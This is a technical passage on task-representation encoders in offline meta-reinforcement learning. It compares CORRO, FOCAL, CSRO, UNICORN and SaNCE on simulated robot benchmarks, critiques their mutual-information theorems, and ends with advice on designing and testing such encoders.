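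In the dock example, the anchor might be "step left, reward 1" and the negative "step left, reward 0", which differs only in reward. The positive usually has a different state and action from the anchor, so encoding those features makes the negatives look like better matches than the positive. The loss therefore discourages the encoder from relying on the policy's typical states and actions.

Recordings rarely contain the same state and action in every task, so CORRO has to construct its negatives. One version trains a generative model on the recordings from all tasks and samples rewards and next states from it. Another adds random noise to the anchor's reward, which is suitable only when tasks differ just in their rewards.

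Yuan and Lu compared these versions in a task where a simulated robot must run at a target speed. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. "Other policies" means that policies trained on arbitrary tasks gathered the context.

| Source of the negatives | Contrastive loss | Return, usual policies | Return, other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generative model for all tasks | 0.07 | −33.7 | −89.7 |
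| Noise added to the reward | 0.83 | −34.3 | −84.5 |
| A separate model for each task | 0.04 | −40.8 | −245.3 |
| Real transitions from other tasks | 1.20 | −34.1 | −97.6 |

The worst encoder had the lowest loss. With 20 training tasks, its loss of 0.04 would give a mutual-information estimate of 2.96 nats, close to the maximum of 3.00, while the best encoder's loss would give only 2.17. The losses are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of negatives, but a designer who chose by loss would still have picked the worst version. Yuan and Lu attribute that version's poor performance to inaccurate predictions on states and actions missing from a task's own recordings.

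The method in the last row uses ordinary negatives, whose states and actions differ from the anchor's, yet its return of −97.6 is far better than FOCAL's −204.1. Replacing FOCAL's loss with InfoNCE barely changed the return (−208.2). Most of the improvement therefore came from encoding single transitions instead of whole trajectories, and matching the states and actions added comparatively little. A single step reveals less about a policy than a sequence does. In the dock example, one step gives odds of 9 to 1 instead of 729 to 1.

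Changing how the agent collects context can matter even more. FOCAL scored −41.6 and CORRO −42.9 in the same task when a random policy gathered the context. CSRO, a later method, also begins each test with random exploration, according to *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This is a simple safeguard where random actions are safe and likely to reveal the task.

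### A theorem that ranks the methods

Li and colleagues, whose running-robot example illustrated this shift in the first section, propose a theory that covers all three methods. It is called UNICORN. They split the context $X$ into $X_b$, the states and actions, and $X_t$, the rewards and next states. With $Z$ for the embedding and $M$ for the task, their central theorem states that, up to constants,

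$$I(Z;X_t \mid X_b) \;\le\; I(Z;M) \;\le\; I(Z;X)$$

In this analysis, CORRO maximizes a lower bound on $I(Z;M)$ and FOCAL maximizes an upper bound. CSRO falls between the two because it adds a penalty on the information between the embedding and the states and actions. Raising an upper bound need not raise $I(Z;M)$, which would explain why FOCAL is fragile. CORRO should be more robust because it raises a lower bound.

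The chain rule behind this account is exact and useful:

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X_t \mid X_b) + I(Z;X_b)$$

The last term reflects how the policy tends to act, along with any real information about the task in the states the agent visited. CSRO penalizes that term directly.

The upper bound in the theorem is correct, because encoding a context cannot add information about the task. But the lower bound depends on the constants that the proof drops. With them restored, and with discrete rewards and states, the argument gives

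$$I(Z;M) \ge I(Z;X_t \mid X_b) - H(X_t \mid X_b)$$

The embedding cannot remove more uncertainty about $X_t$ than there was to begin with, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The proof therefore shows only that $I(Z;M)$ is nonnegative, which is always true.

Without the constants, the inequality can fail. Suppose each reward includes a fair coin flip independent of the task. An encoder that records only the flip has $I(Z;X_t \mid X_b) = \log 2$ but no information about the task.

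Equating FOCAL with the upper bound is also doubtful. FOCAL's positive pairs are different contexts from the same task, and two contexts drawn independently from a task share no more information with each other than either shares with the task. A contrastive loss on such pairs is therefore naturally related to a lower bound on $I(Z;M)$. But $I(Z;M)$ is an unsafe target when measured on the recordings, because an encoder that uses only the direction of travel can come close to maximising it.

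Li and colleagues also tested the methods with 20 training tasks and six random seeds per environment. The table shows the returns when policies trained on other tasks gathered the context. The last column is for their own method, which adds a prediction loss to FOCAL's loss.

| Environment | FOCAL | CORRO | CSRO | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running forwards or backwards | 861 | 245 | 458 | 1,296 |
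| Running at a target speed | −97 | −112 | −102 | −94 |
| Ant, target direction | 173 | 120 | 233 | 236 |
| Hopper, changed physics | 297 | 272 | 301 | 304 |
| Walker, changed physics | 286 | 213 | 279 | 407 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 2,316 | 2,322 | 2,801 | 2,604 |

CORRO did worse than FOCAL in five of the six environments and nearly tied it in the other, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A lower starting level does not explain this, because compared with returns on familiar contexts, CORRO lost less than FOCAL only in the ant environment.

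These results also conflict with Yuan and Lu's, where CORRO was much more robust than FOCAL at running at a target speed. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues list all three methods as encoding transitions. FOCAL's −97 is almost the same as the −97.6 that Yuan and Lu obtained with single transitions and ordinary negatives, though the two studies used different learning algorithms, so the match may be partly coincidence.

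The recorded data also affects the results. On ant data from expert policies, CORRO scored −14 with unfamiliar contexts, while FOCAL scored 246 and UNICORN 262. Experts on different tasks rarely take the same actions in the same states, so CORRO's generator has little basis for producing realistic negatives. CORRO also failed on data from random and half-trained policies.

### Adding prediction to the contrast

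UNICORN's main version trains a decoder to predict the reward and next state from the embedding, the state and the action. The decoder can predict well only if the embedding contains relevant information missing from the state and action, such as the location of the dock. With the ant and unfamiliar contexts, combining prediction with FOCAL's contrastive loss scored 236, compared with 200 for prediction alone and 173 for the contrastive loss alone. This supports combining them, although the theorem does not explain the gain.

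New tasks were much harder to generalise to than new policies. When Li and colleagues trained the ant on 20 neighbouring directions and tested it on the remaining ones, only an agent that also learned from imagined transitions achieved a positive return. The decoder produced those transitions from slightly altered task embeddings.

Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, extend prediction to several steps. They encode each state as $x$ and let a network $D$ predict the next encoding from the current one, the action and the task embedding. Another network $R$ predicts the reward. Both use their own predicted encodings as input for later steps:

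$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\Big(\lVert D(\hat{x}_{t+h},a_{t+h},z)-x_{t+h+1}\rVert^2 + \big(R(\hat{x}_{t+h},a_{t+h},z)-r_{t+h}\big)^2\Big)$$

The context encoder trains on both this loss and a contrastive loss. Combining them addresses the problem of the unrelated speed codes, because one shared network must predict correctly from every embedding. This favours embeddings that vary smoothly with speed but does not guarantee them.

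In a running task that varied both target speed and body length, prediction alone separated the two factors better than one-step reconstruction. Adding the contrastive loss made the tasks easier to distinguish and gave the best overall representation. Across simulated robots and manipulation tasks, the combination of prediction and contrastive loss also generalised better than FOCAL, CSRO and UNICORN. The agents gathered their own context during these tests, so the comparison includes a realistic change of policy. Entirely new types of manipulation task remained difficult for every method.

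Nakhaei and colleagues also bound the error in predicted values by adding up the errors from encoding states, modelling the dynamics and identifying the task. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies errors in the transition probabilities by 9,900 times the largest reward, so it is too loose to predict returns. Their measurements are more useful because they show that identifying the task was the largest source of error in most experiments. This suggests that work on the context encoder is worthwhile.

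### Skill-aware mutual information

The encoders so far try to distinguish every task, even when two tasks call for the same behaviour. In the cube-moving example from the first section, a robot should lift the cube whenever friction is high, and the exact friction may not matter. Yu and colleagues therefore propose skill-aware mutual information (SaMI). With $C$ for the context embedding, $\Pi$ for the skill (the policy conditioned on that embedding) and $T$ for the trajectory, the objective is

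$$\text{SaMI} = I(C;T) - I(C;T \mid \Pi)$$

Suppose there are eight equally likely friction levels, four that require pushing and four that require lifting, and trajectories reveal the level exactly. The context and trajectory share $\log 8$, or 2.08, nats of information. Once the skill is known, $\log 4$, or 1.39, nats remain. SaMI is the difference, 0.69 nats, which is just enough to choose between pushing and lifting.

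The skill is by definition a function of the context embedding, so SaMI reduces to $I(\Pi;T)$, the information between skill and trajectory, which is close to the usual objective of skill discovery. This is smaller than $I(C;T)$ only if different embeddings produce the same skill. If each embedding gives a slightly different policy, SaMI equals $I(C;T)$.

Yu and colleagues train the encoder with a loss called SaNCE, which has the same formula as InfoNCE but uses different pairs. Anchors and positives are trajectories with high returns in the current task, and negatives are trajectories with low returns in the same task. The loss also has a weight that grows once the embeddings of positives and negatives are far enough apart.

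SaNCE alone does not train the encoder to represent friction, because friction is the same for the positive and all the negatives. It trains the encoder to distinguish successful from unsuccessful behaviour, which can be inferred from the rewards in the trajectory. That information may be useful in itself, because the policy should try lifting if pushing has failed so far. The ordinary reinforcement learning loss also trains the encoder and can lead it to represent friction.

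As with CLIPO, $\log K - \mathcal{L}$ is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on SaMI, the intended mutual information, because the negatives are chosen for their poor results.

### Is the mutual information always above log K?

Yu and colleagues' argument for SaNCE starts from a lemma about any two dependent variables:

$$I_{\text{InfoNCE}} \le \log K \le I(x;y)$$

The first inequality is the log-K cap. The second is false in general. For example, two fair bits that agree 55% of the time are dependent, but their mutual information is only 0.005 nats, well below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The proof is circular because its claim that $I(x;y) \ge \log K$ always holds during training depends on choosing $K$ to satisfy that inequality.

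The cap and the ordinary lower bound still hold, but the full lemma holds only when the variables share at least $\log K$ nats of mutual information.

That case does not cover all of the paper's experiments. The robot-arm benchmark has six training combinations of mass and friction, so two independent trajectories from one task share at most $\log 6$, or 1.79 nats, of information. The batch size there is 256, which gives a cap of $\log 256$, or 5.55 nats. In the MuJoCo locomotion tests, the batch size is 12, so the cap is 2.48 nats if all 12 items serve as candidates. The walking robot's nine training tasks amount to 2.20 nats, which is below that cap. The slim humanoid's 25 tasks amount to 3.22 nats, so the cap could matter there.

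According to a second lemma, SaNCE gives a tighter estimate than InfoNCE with the same $K$. The proof derives an upper bound for each estimator from the number of trajectories available for sampling, but comparing these bounds does not show which estimate is higher. The lemma also states that SaNCE is still subject to the log-K cap.

### Results on unseen dynamics

The experiments are stronger than the theory. Yu and colleagues added SaNCE to CCM, which already had an InfoNCE loss, and to TESAC, which trained its context encoder only on the reinforcement learning loss. In the robot-arm benchmark, the "moderate" tests combined masses and frictions that had not occurred together in training, and the "extreme" tests included values three times the training maximum. The table shows average success rates over five seeds.

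| Agent | Training | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESAC | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| TESAC with SaNCE | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| CCM | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| CCM with SaNCE | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

The increase from 0.29 to 0.36 is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.35, but the paper reports a p-value of about 0.001 from a paired t-test. If the pairs are the five seeds, the gain must have been nearly identical in all of them, which would be surprising given such a large spread. Most attempts at the extreme tasks still failed.

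The learned behaviour gives clearer support. CCM mostly lifted the cube and failed when it weighed 30 kg, while TESAC mostly pushed it and struggled when friction was high. With SaNCE, CCM pushed heavy cubes and lifted lighter ones.

The MuJoCo tests varied the mass and joint damping of simulated robots, and in some cases disabled joints. These are CCM's average returns on the extreme tasks in six of the ten environments:

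| Environment | CCM | CCM with SaNCE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slim humanoid | 2,887 | 6,473 | 0.008 |
| Hopper with disabled joints | 1,009 | 2,059 | 0.0002 |
| Ant with disabled legs | 1,527 | 2,007 | 0.008 |
| Walker | 2,519 | 3,481 | 0.022 |
| Ant | 4,700 | 5,215 | 0.163 |
| Hopper | 1,452 | 1,451 | 0.969 |

SaNCE improved CCM most on the hardest tests. The improvement was significant in seven of ten environments on extreme tasks, but in only one on moderate tasks and two in training, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Yu and colleagues say the hopper and the ant did not gain because one skill is enough for every variation. But the walker also learned a single skill and still improved, so the benefit is not limited to switching between skills.

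Predicting the dynamics remains a strong alternative. On extreme tasks with a running robot, a planning agent based on CaDM, a context-aware dynamics model, scored 4,662, compared with 1,926 for CCM with SaNCE. Yu and colleagues took the CaDM score from the CaDM paper, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Fu and colleagues' finding that prediction helps when the mass changes.

None of this shows that a tighter bound caused the improvement, because SaNCE changes the positives, the negatives and the loss weight together. Compared with TESAC, it also adds a contrastive loss. Separating these causes would require the same test of the cap as for new backgrounds, and a run of CCM with SaNCE's positives and negatives but CCM's original loss weight.

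Yu and colleagues varied the contrastive batch size from 8 to 512 on training tasks. If the batch size sets $K$, this raises the $\log K$ cap from 2.08 to 6.24 nats, yet agents with SaNCE performed about equally well across this range. Yu and colleagues interpret this as progress against the cap, but it is equally consistent with the cap having had little effect on these agents in the first place.

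### Building and testing a task encoder

When the policy that gathers the context may change, a good starting design encodes each transition separately, pools the encodings, and trains with both a contrastive loss and a loss for predicting rewards and next states. Multi-step prediction is worth adding if important dynamics, such as a delayed motor response, only become visible over several steps. CORRO's negatives make sense when data from different tasks overlap in their states and actions. If only the rewards differ, adding noise to the rewards is a simpler way to make negatives and does not require overlap. SaNCE is most promising when tasks require different behaviours and the agent already succeeds often enough for returns to vary.

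The test should change the task and the data-collecting policy separately. In a simulator, a designer can run every policy in every task, train a probe to predict the task from the embeddings of some policies' data, and test it on data from the others. If accuracy collapses, the encoder has probably learned the policies' habits. The returns need the same separation:

| Test task | Policy that gathers the context | What a low return suggests |
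|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar for that task | The agent has not learned the training tasks |
| Familiar | Trained for another task | The encoder relies on the policy's habits |
| New | The agent's own test-time policy | The agent cannot infer or handle the new task |

When an agent fails on new tasks, giving the policy the true friction or goal in place of the embedding helps to find the cause, provided the policy was trained with that input. If the return recovers, the context encoder is at fault. Otherwise, the policy may not know how to act under the new conditions. Running the new-task test with randomly gathered context also helps, since a poor embedding may only mean that the agent never tried the action that would have revealed the task.
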